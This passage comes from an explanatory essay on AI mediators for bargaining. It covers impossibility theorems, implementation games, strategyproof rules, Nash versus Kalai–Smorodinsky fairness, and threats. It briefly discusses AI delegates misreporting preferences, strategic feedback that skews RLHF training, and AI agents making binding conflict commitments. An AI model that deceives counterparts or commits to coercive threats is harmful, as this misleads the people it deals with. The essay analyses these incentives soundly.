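2. A buyer who values the object at $61 could pretend to value it at $60. Whenever that report won the object, this buyer would be $1 better off than a true $60 buyer. To keep the $61 buyer honest, the mechanism must therefore let that buyer expect correspondingly more. The same applies to the seller in reverse.
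3. The least eager buyer and seller must expect at least zero, or they would refuse to take part.
4. Together, these requirements set a minimum for what both people must gain on average. If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, this minimum is more than the sales are worth.

For example, if both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120, the buyer and the seller must each expect to gain $20, but the sales create only $20 in total on average, so an outsider would have to contribute the other $20. Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism makes the sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $30.

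The assumption that values can fall anywhere in a range matters. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then works perfectly, because only the pair that should trade, a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, accepts it.

The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, including haggling, so it gives no reason to prefer haggling to a mediator. But it also means no mediator can guarantee both honest reports and every worthwhile sale.

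### Games that lead to the solution

The mediator can also stop asking for preferences and instead set up a game in which well-informed parties, each acting in its own interest, reach the solution it would have computed. The economist Hervé Moulin designed such a game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in 1984. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes how it works with two parties.

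1. Each party bids a probability.
2. The party with the lower bid becomes the leader and proposes an agreement.
3. The other party accepts or rejects it. If it rejects, it gets its favourite deal, except that there is no deal at all with a probability equal to the leader's bid.

A low bid lets a party lead, but it also makes rejection less risky for the other side, so the leader has to offer more. In the barter example, the largest possible gains are 18 for Bill and 8.5 for Jack. Suppose both men bid 50% and Bill wins the tie. Rejection would give Jack an average gain of 4.25, so Bill can offer him 4.25 and keep 13.5. Jack would have done better to bid slightly less, because he could then have offered Bill 9 and kept 6.

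This undercutting stops when both bid about 38%. The leader then has to offer the other man 62% of that man's largest possible gain, and keeps 62% of his own. Bill gains 11.17 and Jack 5.28, exactly as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Neither would gain more by bidding lower. If Bill bid 30%, for example, he would have to offer Jack 5.95 and could keep only 9.15.

The mediator runs this auction without knowing anyone's utilities, but Bill's and Jack's delegates need to know them. Suppose Jack leads with a bid of 38%, and his delegate offers Bill a deal worth 10, wrongly thinking that Bill will accept it. Bill's delegate rejects the offer because rejection is worth 11.17 to Bill on average. The lottery then gives Bill either his favourite deal or no deal, and Jack gains nothing in either case.

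A delegate that knows both utility functions can secure at least the Kalai–Smorodinsky gain for its person by bidding 38%, whatever the other side bids. A delegate that misjudges the other side has no such guarantee, so delegates that are better at modeling other people have an advantage in the game, much as they do when lying to the mediator. The mediator could calculate the best bids for both sides, but it would need their utility functions and would again have to rely on honest reports.

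*Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) presents a four-stage game that can produce either formula's solution. One party names a pair of utility levels, and the other can accept it or replace it with another pair that has the same score under the chosen formula. For the Nash solution, the score is the product of the two levels. A round of offers follows, and these levels determine what each party can fall back on. Neither party has to describe its preferences, but again each has to know the other's.

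For larger groups, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, found that simply extending Moulin's auction to the lexicographic rule does not work. A party can exaggerate its own utility in its bid, and no other party's threat to reject the proposal deters it. They replace the auction with a knockout tournament between proposed outcomes, which leads to the right solution if all the parties know each other's preferences and each could take the entire gain in its favourite outcome.

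Some games need much less calculation. In the game in Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), one person offers a set of options. The other either picks from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first person must choose. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the first person wants 0 and the second wants 1. If the first person offers only the numbers up to 0.3, the second can reply with those from 0.7 upwards, and the first has to settle for 0.7. If the first person instead offers everything up to 0.5, the outcome is 0.5. The result is a compromise, though not generally the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky one. For a complicated contract, a delegate would still need to know which large sets of options the other side could use to its advantage.

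### Limiting what people can report

A mediator can also make lying harder by restricting the problems it handles or the kinds of report it accepts. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied when an agent gains by lying to an automated negotiation mechanism. In their best-known example, delivery agents exchange letters to reduce travel, and an agent can hide some of its letters or invent others. They found that whether lying helps depends on how the work required for different tasks combines and on which deals the mechanism allows.

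Suppose Ann has one letter to deliver on the west road, a trip that costs 2, and one on the east road, a trip that costs 8. Ben has one letter, for the same place on the east road. Working alone, Ann would incur a cost of 10 and Ben 8, but one person could deliver everything for 10. The mediator draws lots to decide who goes, using the Nash formula to set the odds. If both are honest, Ann goes with probability 0.6, at an average cost of 6. If she hides her western letter, she and Ben appear to be in the same position, so the probability drops to 0.5. But she then has to deliver the hidden letter herself whoever is drawn, so her average cost is still 6, made up of 2 for the west road and an average of 4 for the east.

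In this kind of problem, where one person does all the work and doing tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately, hiding a task brings no advantage. Inventing a task can help in some settings, but it is risky if the other side may be asked to carry the imaginary letter. There is no such check in the folding bike sale, because a seller who exaggerates a minimum price does not have to do anything extra as a result.

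When the parties only have to choose a point on a line, taking the median can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose five people want limits of 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 10% on the disparity an AI system may show, and each prefers a limit closer to their ideal. The mediator chooses the median, 5%. The person who wants 8% cannot raise the limit by asking for 20%. They can change it only by asking for less than 5%, which would move it further from 8%. With two parties, the mediator can add a fixed third value and take the median of the three.

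But the median ignores how much people care, and it relies on the options lying on a line. Osborne (2025), in *Collective choice with privately-known preferences*, gives a more general condition. When people's preferences are private, a satisfactory mechanism exists if there is always a Condorcet winner, an alternative that no other alternative beats in a majority vote. Without that condition, there is generally no such mechanism.

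The Median-then-Nash protocol in *Bargaining Over Bias* uses the median to narrow the options before a Nash bargaining step. In 150 simulated rounds, it always reached agreement and satisfied the stakeholders' preferences about 60% better than Nash bargaining alone. *Bargaining Over Bias* describes the median step as verifiable and auditable, which is a weaker claim than that the whole protocol is strategyproof. A stakeholder who expects the Nash step may still gain by misreporting in the median step, because the median affects which deals remain available.

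The direction-based rule that Gupta and colleagues propose also restricts reports. A delegate cannot exaggerate how strongly its person feels, but it can still report a false direction.

People who help to train an AI system may also misreport what they want from it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove that, with existing methods, even one strategic person can pull the trained system arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. Here too, removing the incentive to misreport can make the result worse. When k people give feedback, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best possible policy in the worst case. Their own method, which uses a median, is only approximately strategyproof, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

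### Checking reports, hiding them and adding parties

If the rule still rewards lying, the mediator can try to catch liars. The algorithm in *Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (2026) combines the Nash product with checks that cost money. It checks when the estimated probability of a lie, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of the check, and it uses the results to update a reputation score. For example, if $40 is at stake and a check costs $2, the algorithm checks when the estimated probability of a lie is above 5%.

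The penalty also has to be large enough to deter lying. If a lie would earn $10 and the mediator catches one liar in five, the fine must exceed $40 to make lying unprofitable on average, even if liars who are caught also lose the $10. Fines that high would seriously harm anyone wrongly accused.

Stated preferences are hard to check. A seller who claims a minimum of $60 for a bike looks suspicious if they offered it for $40 last week, but they may have changed their mind. If Jack says the knife has sentimental value, there may be no evidence either way.

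A delegate is easier to check than a human agent in one respect, because an inspector can examine its instructions and its records of conversations with the person it represents. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that sufficiently advanced AIs might be able to verify each other. But even a perfect inspection would only establish that the delegate passed on what it heard. Jack could lie to his delegate about the knife, and the delegate would send a false report in good faith. Inspection could therefore remove the advantage of having a more cunning AI system, but more cunning people would still have an advantage.

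Secrecy makes lies harder to design and therefore less profitable, as in the earlier example of a seller who did not know the buyer's limit. But if the formula is published, one side can use the price to work out what the other reported. A seller who reported a limit of $30 and receives a price of $55 can infer that the buyer reported $80, and can use that in their next deal. The mediator could make this harder by adding some randomness to the results, but the agreements would be slightly worse.

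Adding parties helps more, because each report then has less influence. Suppose ten sellers with limits of $10, $20 and so on up to $100 each have an identical bike, and ten buyers have the same ten limits. Five sales are worthwhile, and the least valuable pairs the $50 seller with the $60 buyer. The mediator can cancel that sale and use its two limits as prices for the other four, so buyers pay $60 and sellers receive $50. None of the eight traders can improve their price by lying, and the excluded pair could trade only at a loss. The four sales produce $240 of the possible $250 in gains, although the mediator has to keep $40 of it. With one buyer and one seller, the same method would cancel the only sale.

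Having many participants also helps when people divide goods without money. Cole and colleagues designed a second strategyproof mechanism for cases where many people want each item. They motivate it with the privatisation of state companies in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, when over 90% of eligible citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The mechanism first calculates the price each item would have in a market where everyone had one unit of play money. Dividing each price by the same price rounded up to a whole number gives a ratio for each item, and everyone gets at least the smallest of these ratios times their Nash share. With two items priced at 9.5 and 10.1, the ratios are 95% and about 92%, so everyone gets at least about 92% of their Nash share. Two people negotiating a single contract cannot benefit from large numbers in any of these ways.

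### Will delegates go along with it?

Under a strategyproof rule, delegates cannot gain by lying, but they may still misreport. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two language models in an auction in which bidding one's true value is always optimal. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of them, although it came close in the rest, and the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. In a mechanism where small errors matter more, the second model's owner would be at a disadvantage. The mediator could reduce this problem by telling every delegate plainly that lying cannot help.

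Language-model agents seem willing to hand decisions to a mediator when they can see the benefit. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each player is tempted not to. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Recent models consistently defected when they played such games once without help.

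Tewolde and colleagues compared four arrangements. In one, each player could let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knew the mediator's plan in advance. If the mediator cooperates for both players when both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone, then delegating is never worse than acting independently. Mediation and binding contracts were the most effective arrangements, and the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest.

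Delegates have less reason to agree to a mediator in bargaining than in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better with the mediator than on their own and both know all the payoffs. A person with a strong delegate may expect to gain more from haggling. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a market closer to this situation. Agents propose and vote on rules for a mediator, such as splitting the difference between two proposals, then decide for each trade whether to use it. A strong negotiator could therefore send the mediator only the trades it expected to do badly in.

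Sacrificing gains to keep the reports honest makes this problem worse. In the earlier comparison, the person represented by GPT-5 would get about 48% of the possible gains by haggling and 50% through a mediator that wasted none of them. If the mediator had to sacrifice a tenth of the gains to keep the reports honest, that person would get 45% and would do better by haggling.

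## Whether equal treatment requires comparing people's utilities

Suppose that every delegate reports honestly and everyone agrees to use the mediator. Advocates of both formulas say that the agreements treat the parties equally, yet neither formula involves an interpersonal comparison of utilities, which is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. In the barter example, Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's gain of 5 are in different units. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *thirteen ways to split a cake* quotes a standard textbook's claim that the Nash solution "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities", and asks whether that is right. If the mediator never makes such a comparison, in what sense do its agreements treat the parties equally?

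### Doubling one party's numbers

In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, a tariff rate of t gives the candidate country a utility of t and the Union a utility of 1 − t. If the Union's delegate doubles its utility numbers to 2(1 − t), both formulas still give a rate of ½.

The egalitarian solution behaves differently. It maximises the smaller of the two gains,

min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂),

which normally means giving both parties the same gain. With the original numbers it also chooses a tariff of ½. After the doubling, it looks for the rate at which 2(1 − t) = t, which is ⅔. The Union's preferences have not changed, but it now faces a higher tariff because its gains look larger.

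Ehud Kalai, who co-developed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, studied the egalitarian rule in 1977. It is one of the proportional solutions, which fix the ratio of the parties' gains in advance, such as two to one. Kıbrıs explains that the main argument for the egalitarian rule is strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when new agreements become possible. It is the only rule with this property that is also symmetric, doesn't depend on the zero of anyone's utility function, and doesn't miss agreements that are better for everyone.

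Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party can lose when a new agreement becomes possible. Suppose the best agreements lie on a straight line from gains of 0 for the first party and 1 for the second to gains of 1 and 0.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules both give each party about 0.83. Then a new deal that gives the first party 2 and the second party nothing becomes possible. This doubles the first party's aspiration payoff and moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 1.23 and 0.62, while the egalitarian solution stays the same. If the second party's delegate noticed the new deal first, it would have a reason to keep quiet about it under Kalai–Smorodinsky but not under the egalitarian rule.

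Kalai also showed that proportional solutions give the same outcome whether the parties settle everything at once or in stages, using each stage's result as the disagreement point for the next, so no party gains by controlling the agenda.

These advantages depend on someone fixing the units. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) discusses two other rules that need common units: the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the gains, and the equal-loss rule, which makes each party fall short of its aspiration payoff by the same amount. The table shows what five rules choose in the barter example, first with Nash's numbers and then after Jack's delegate doubles all of Jack's numbers. Jack's gains are in the original units throughout.

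| Rule | Bill, Jack: original numbers | Bill, Jack: Jack's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 6.75, 6.75 | 10.80, 5.40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.17, 5.28 | 11.17, 5.28 |
| Nash | 12, 5 | 12, 5 |
| Equal loss | 13.67, 4.17 | 11.40, 5.20 |
| Utilitarian | anything from 14, 4 to 18, 0 | anything from 12, 5 to 14, 4 |

Doubling Jack's utility numbers hurts him under the egalitarian rule, because he then seems to need less of the trade to gain as much as Bill. It helps him under the equal-loss and utilitarian rules.

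### Why a mediator might avoid comparisons

The table contains one argument for scale invariance. A delegate could understate its person's gains under the egalitarian rule or overstate them under the utilitarian one, and no evidence about the person's choices could expose the lie. Answers about gambles show only how much the person wants one thing relative to another, so someone who cares little about any deal can give the same answers as someone who is desperate for one. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a delegate gains nothing from this lie, but it could still gain from others, such as Jack's claim about the knife.

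Rachmilevitch adds that scale invariance can be a principle of justice even when utilities are comparable. Suppose two neighbours divide a plot of land, and their utilities measure what they would pay for a share. One would pay $1,000 for the whole plot and the other $10,000, and each would pay half as much for half of it. Under an efficient and scale-invariant rule, the shares don't depend on how strongly either neighbour wants the land, so the keener one can't demand more for being keener and the other can't exploit that eagerness.

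The same principle covers risks outside the negotiation. If the second neighbour has a 30% chance of later losing the land for an unrelated reason, every share is already worth 30% less to that neighbour. Under scale invariance, this does not change what the first neighbour gets.

### The exchange rate inside the Nash formula

The Nash solution contains an exchange rate between people's utilities, which the formula determines. If 12 of Bill's units and 5 of Jack's each count as 1, the Nash trade gives each man a gain of 1, and no possible trade gives them more than 2 in total, as a step in Nash's proof showed. At that rate, the Nash trade is both the egalitarian solution and a utilitarian one. Rachmilevitch credits John Harsanyi with first proving that such a rate exists. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, sees such comparisons as part of bargaining itself, since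 bargainers must decide not only what they want but "how badly they want it".

However, the rate depends on which deals are available. If Jack's knife were not for sale, the Nash solution would give Bill 8 and Jack 6. One of Jack's units would then count as 1.33 of Bill's instead of 2.4, even though neither man's tastes or circumstances had changed. The rate therefore can't measure how much the trade matters to Jack compared with Bill. The two men gain equally only when their units are converted at this rate, which the formula sets so that their gains are equal.

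Rachmilevitch gives a better reason to think that the two formulas are consistent with comparisons of people's utilities, even though neither formula uses them. With two parties, Nash is the only continuous and scale-invariant rule under which each party always gets at least the smaller of its egalitarian and utilitarian gains, given a suitable choice among agreements that tie for the highest total. (A continuous rule's result changes only slightly when the feasible set changes slightly.) Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant rule that guarantees each party at least the smaller of its egalitarian and equal-loss gains. In the table, Nash gives Jack 5, less than the 6.75 he would get from the egalitarian rule but more than he would get from the utilitarian rule. These guarantees hold whichever units are the right ones for comparing utilities. With three or more parties, however, no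 scale-invariant rule can offer the first guarantee.

### When one person's need is greater

Suppose Ada has severe pain and Ben has a slightly stiff neck. They have to divide 12 painkiller tablets, and neither gets any if they disagree. For each of them, every tablet helps as much as the one before. Both delegates honestly report a utility of 0 for no tablets, ½ for six and 1 for all twelve. The reports are identical, so both formulas give Ada and Ben six tablets each. A tablet might relieve a hundred times as much suffering for Ada as for Ben, but the reports don't include that difference. Even if Ada's delegate multiplied all her numbers by 100, the division would stay the same, because both formulas are scale invariant.

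Critics of scale invariance object that a fair division of the tablets must depend on who gains more from them. That seems right, but whether the comparison favours Ada depends on the rule. If the mediator knew the true figures and used the egalitarian rule, Ada would get about an eighth of one tablet and Ben would get the rest, because he gains so little per tablet that he needs nearly all of them to match her gain. The utilitarian rule would give Ada all twelve. A rule based on how well off people end up, instead of how much they gain, would also favour Ada as long as her pain left her worse off than Ben.

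To use a comparison of people's utilities, the mediator also needs a principle for deciding whether a larger gain per tablet is a reason to give someone more tablets or fewer.

### A fairness test for unknown units

In *Fair Bargains*, Marco Mariotti accepts that comparisons of utility between people are meaningful but doubts that an arbitrator can make them. He quotes an analogy with the question of whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which has an answer even if nobody can find it. Mariotti thinks an arbitrator who knew that playing the trumpet benefits one person twice as much as playing the drums benefits another should use this to decide how much each may play. Without such knowledge, the arbitrator should at least choose an agreement that would not prove unjust if the true units of utility became known.

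He tests for injustice with the Suppes–Sen principle. An agreement fails if another feasible agreement would be better for everyone, possibly after people swap places. For example, gains of 3 and 7 fail if gains of 8 and 4 are possible, because swapping the second pair gives 4 and 8, which is better for both people. The test compares utilities between people, but it doesn't consider who gets the larger gain.

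Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that passes this test in every problem, whatever the true units are. It passes because it has the largest product of gains, and swapping two gains does not change their product. An agreement that beat the Nash solution after a swap would need a larger product, so no such agreement exists.

The barter example shows how Kalai–Smorodinsky fails. Suppose one of Jack's units is worth 2.25 of Bill's. The gains in Bill's units are as follows.

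| | Bill | Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | 11.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.17 | 11.87 |

The better-off man gains 12 under Nash but only 11.87 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the worse-off man gains 11.25 under Nash but 11.17 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. By this test, a mediator that used the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula would have committed an injustice and been unable to detect it. Any other scale-invariant rule would fail similarly for some problem and some choice of units.

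One could object that a swap is irrelevant if the parties could never carry it out, since Jack may have no way to get what Bill got. Mariotti replies that the theorem still holds if the test counts only cases in which the swapped version of the chosen agreement is feasible. The Nash solution also passes a stricter test, in which the people may trade places with some probability rather than with certainty.

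The principle is weak, though. Sen recommended it as common ground between utilitarianism and the view that the worst-off person should do as well as possible, so it doesn't settle their disagreements. In Mariotti's example, Kalai–Smorodinsky fails the principle by giving the parties 0.78 and 0.69, whereas Nash passes with the less equal 0.625 and 1. Six tablets each for Ada and Ben also passes, because no other division would be better for both people, whether or not they swapped places. The theorem gives a mediator that can't compare utilities a good reason to prefer Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky, but it doesn't improve Ada's share.

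### Roemer's charge that utilities are too thin

Mariotti limits his conclusion to cases where utilities alone are enough to decide what is fair. The economist John Roemer has argued that utilities alone are not enough in matters of justice, because they do not show what the parties are dividing.

de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, illustrates how much utilities leave out with five problems that look identical once someone plots them as utilities. In one, two people can make up to $4 between them, and the obvious agreement gives each $2. In another, one person can make up to $16 and the other up to $4, and the agreement with the same utilities gives them average profits of $8 and $2. In a third, the two people divide four apples and four bananas. One cares only about the number of pieces of fruit, while the other wants a mixture. The symmetry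 axiom requires equal utilities in all five problems, although only the first is obviously symmetric in any everyday sense.

Roemer concluded that principles of justice must take account of which goods people are dividing. Times Higher Education's *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a review of his later book on distributive justice, gives the example of a food that may be essential to nutrition or merely nice to eat. Roemer argued that once the theory includes such information, no small set of clear and appealing axioms will single out one rule.

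Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agrees that the identity of the goods matters but rejects part of Roemer's argument for this. Roemer had argued that anyone who wants to equalise resources will end up equalising welfare. In his example, Bob gets less from his share of corn than Andrea does because their endorphins, the body's natural painkillers, differ. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, equalising all resources seems to mean equalising how well people feel. But one of Roemer's axioms requires the same division whenever the utilities match, even if the goods are different and there is no hidden resource. Scanlon points out that only someone who already thought utilities were all that mattered would be likely to accept this axiom.

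Scanlon proposes to measure people's shares by interests they have in common, such as food, shelter and education, even though their tastes differ. In his example, equality of welfare would require other people to compensate someone whose religion imposes heavy burdens and a great deal of guilt. Scanlon finds that odd, because believers accept such burdens out of conviction and do not regard them as bad luck. On his view, justice requires a fair opportunity to practise a religion, but not equal satisfaction from it. A strong preference also gives a person little claim until they say what interest lies behind it. Ada could name relief from severe pain, and Ben could name nothing comparable.

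de Clippel offers a partial defence of Nash. He restates Nash's axioms in terms of actual goods and lotteries over them, and adds the requirement that the agreement must not depend on what people think of outcomes they cannot reach. Together these lead back to the Nash solution, so its defenders don't have to assume from the start that only utilities matter. (A similar result holds for Kalai–Smorodinsky only when the parties may bargain over several goods.)

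The extra requirement would rule out one obvious way of measuring need. To find out how much a tablet matters to Ada, a delegate could ask whether she would give up a day's wages for it, or a week's. If wages are not part of the deal, the mediator would have to ignore her answer.

### A mediator that asks only for directions

Gupta and colleagues want to use even less information about utilities. Their direction-based mediator, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, gives the same result after any change to someone's utility numbers that preserves the order of their preferences. Doubling all the numbers preserves that order, and so does squaring them if they are all positive.

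According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley proved that with two parties, a rule that uses only utilities can achieve this only by letting one party dictate the result or by always choosing disagreement. In the tariff example, the candidate's utility could change from t to √t and the Union's from 1 − t to 1 − √t. Both would still rank all the tariffs in the same order, and the feasible set would be the same, because the two utilities still add up to 1. The rule must therefore choose the same pair of utilities as before. But if that pair is ½ and ½, the tariff falls from ½ to ¼ although neither party's ranking has changed. Only tariffs of 0 and 1 avoid this problem. With three or more parties, less extreme rules are possible.

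The mediator that Gupta and colleagues propose avoids this result by working with the terms of the agreement, such as prices and dates, instead of utilities.

1. The mediator finds out each party's favourite terms.
2. It starts from some draft and asks each party in which direction it would most like to change the terms.
3. It moves the draft in all these directions at once, giving more weight to parties whose favourite terms are further away.
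4. It repeats this, usually in smaller and smaller steps, until the pulls cancel out.

If xₖ is the current draft, bᵢ is party i's favourite, gᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction party i prefers, and αₖ is the size of the step, the next draft is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ Σᵢ ‖xₖ − bᵢ‖ gᵢ.

In the example of the two parties choosing a number between 0 and 1, one wants 0 and the other wants 1. At 0.7, the first pulls down with a strength of 0.7 and the second pulls up with a strength of 0.3, so the number falls until it reaches ½. It also ends at ½ when the first party's loss is the fourth power of the distance, a change that moved the Nash solution to about 0.60. Without these weights, the two pulls would be equal and cancel everywhere, so the number would stay wherever it started.

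Gupta and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on the order of the parties, and that no small change from the point where the process stops would help everyone at the same rate or better. If the parties' losses are smooth and curve upwards like a bowl, the process always settles and the result is efficient. If the process has only one possible stopping point, it also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

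The delegates never have to rate drafts numerically. The mediator can ask them whether one draft is better than another and estimate the directions from enough "yes", "no" or "indifferent" answers. In one experiment, ten simulated investors shared a fund of up to 50 stocks. Even when the mediator asked each investor fewer questions per step than there were stocks, it typically ended closer to the exact solution than it had started. In another experiment, ten agents chose positions on a plane. Squaring the size of five agents' costs shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in those agents' favour, but the direction-based solution remained fair to both groups.

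But the weights replace one comparison with another. The mediator assumes that people equally far from their favourite terms have equally strong claims, and distance depends on units. Suppose two parties negotiate a fuel standard, and one wants 20 miles per gallon and the other 60. The mediator chooses 40. If the same parties state the standard in gallons per 100 miles, their favourites are 5 and 1⅔, and the mediator chooses 3⅓, which is 30 miles per gallon. Whoever picks the units can therefore move the result by 10 miles per gallon without anyone's preferences changing. When the parties are negotiating a single number, a party can also pull the result towards itself by claiming a more extreme favourite.

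The formula also leaves out the disagreement point. If the folding bike's price can be anything from $0 to $200, the buyer wants $0 and the seller wants $200, so the mediator sets the price at $100. The buyer, who would pay at most $80, would refuse. Ada and Ben both want all the tablets, so they would again get six each.

### What would settle the matter

People would first have to agree on the mediator's purpose. If it is only to stop the person with the better delegate from getting more, scale invariance is enough. It may even be an advantage, because comparing utilities would give the delegates one more number to manipulate. In many commercial deals, the question makes little difference. For the bike, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and a rule of equal dollar gains all give a price of $55, at which the buyer and seller each gain $25.

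If the mediator divides medicine, housing or care, people will probably expect it to respond to need. It then needs a measure of people's gains that does not come from their delegates' utility functions. Money is a convenient measure, but a rich person with a stiff neck may offer more for a tablet than a poor person in agony can afford. Scanlon's shared interests suggest a measure such as hours of severe pain or nights without shelter, which an outsider can at least partly check. For example, a doctor could assess Ada and Ben on a published pain scale, which would leave their delegates much less room to exaggerate. The hospital would still have to decide in advance whether the tablets should relieve as much pain as possible or go first to whoever is suffering most.

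## Whether disagreement points and attitudes to risk count as bargaining strength

Two people with identical delegates can report honestly and still get very different results from the same mediator, because one may have a better fallback if there is no deal, or may mind risk less. Since the mediator's inputs include fallbacks and attitudes to risk, both formulas reward a good fallback and usually penalise a dislike of risk. Advocates of the mediator can argue that a fair procedure ought to respect these features of a person's own situation, while critics see them as a form of bargaining strength.

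### A better fallback

Suppose Carla and Dan have to divide $100, and each values every dollar equally. If they fail to agree, Carla gets nothing and Dan gets $40. An agreement therefore gives them $60 more in total. The Nash solution splits this $60 equally, so Carla gets $30 and Dan gets $70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result here. Each extra dollar in Dan's fallback moves 50 cents from Carla to him.

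A person's fallback can depend on their delegate's skill. In the folding bike sale, limits of $30 for the seller and $80 for the buyer led to a price of $55. If the buyer's delegate searches the market and finds an identical bike for $60, the buyer's honest limit falls to $60 and the price falls to $45. The delegate's skill at searching saves the buyer $10 without any haggling or lying.

A mediator could weaken this effect by treating an outside offer as the minimum a party must get, instead of as the point from which it measures the party's gains. The buyer would still pay $55, since that is already better than buying the other bike. If the other bike cost $50, the buyer would pay $50, instead of $40 under the usual method. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar treatment for coalitions, which are groups of parties that could make a deal without the rest. In their solution, the formula subtracts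 disagreement payoffs from the parties' payoffs but uses a coalition's threat only to limit which agreements it can choose.

The floor protects everyone's right to walk away, but the mediator needs to know more than each person's limit to apply it. One buyer may refuse to pay over $60 because the bike is worth no more to them, and another because a nearby shop sells the same bike for $60. The mediator would have to ask for their reasons to distinguish the two.

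### Threats

Dan's $40 came from outside the negotiation, but a party can also change the disagreement point on purpose. Nash built this into his 1953 model, which has three steps.

1. Each party commits itself to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement.
2. Each party names the payoff it demands.
3. If the two demands are feasible together, both parties get what they asked for. If not, they carry out their threats.

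The threats determine the disagreement point, and the demands then lead to the Nash solution for that point. Kıbrıs explains that Nash singled out one pair of demands by supposing that incompatible demands have a small chance of succeeding anyway, and then letting that chance shrink to zero. Nash intended the threats to matter, and Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, quotes his requirement that each participant can still use "all the essential strength of his position".

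Suppose Carla and Dan would both get nothing if they simply parted. Carla could sue Dan, which would cost her $10 and him $30. Dan could make a public complaint, which would cost him $5 and her $15. The table shows how they would divide the $100.

| Carla, Dan | Dan makes no threat | Dan threatens to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Carla makes no threat | $50, $50 | $45, $55 |
| Carla threatens to sue | $60, $40 | $55, $45 |

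Carla and Dan each do better by making the threat, whatever the other does. The threats cause no losses, because the two reach an agreement and never carry them out.

But if the talks failed, Carla would rather keep her $10 than sue, so Dan has little reason to believe her. Nash therefore assumed an umpire who holds the parties to their threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties play repeatedly and can sign contracts.

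A carelessly designed mediator could play the role of Nash's umpire by letting delegates declare what they will do if talks fail and then holding them to it. Carla's threat to sue would then be credible, and she would get an extra $10.

In *Justice as Fairness*, the philosopher John Rawls (1958) objected to calling such results fair: "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He was criticizing R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. This gives Matthew the better threat, so Braithwaite's method awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then imagined that Matthew was a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke a violinist. The same method would let Matthew play as often as he liked.

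Rawls blamed the mistake on starting from a particular dispute and taking the parties' preferences and positions as given, which is also what a bargaining formula does. He wanted people to agree on general principles first, knowing that those principles would also bind them in future circumstances they could not foresee.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He rejects threats, wealth, political power and native endowments as a basis for political justice. However, he is writing about the principles that regulate a society's basic structure, so it doesn't follow that someone buying a bike must ignore the option of buying one at a nearby shop.

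Political philosophers in an opposing tradition, from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, see morality as an arrangement that benefits everyone who takes part. People with good alternatives then need a reason to join, so a fair agreement may have to reflect their bargaining power. This is a good argument for giving Dan at least his $40, but a poor one for also giving him half of the remaining $60. It doesn't support counting Carla's lawsuit as bargaining power, because suing would leave her worse off than walking away.

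### Delegates that bind themselves in advance

Carla's threat was weak because she could change her mind. AI delegates may be able to rule that out. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes two AI agents that prepare for a negotiation by making binding commitments about what they will demand and what they will do if it fails, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or starting a conflict. The commitments can be conditional. An agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. A developer could make a commitment binding by fine-tuning the agent, and the other side could verify the result with tools that examine a model's internal workings.

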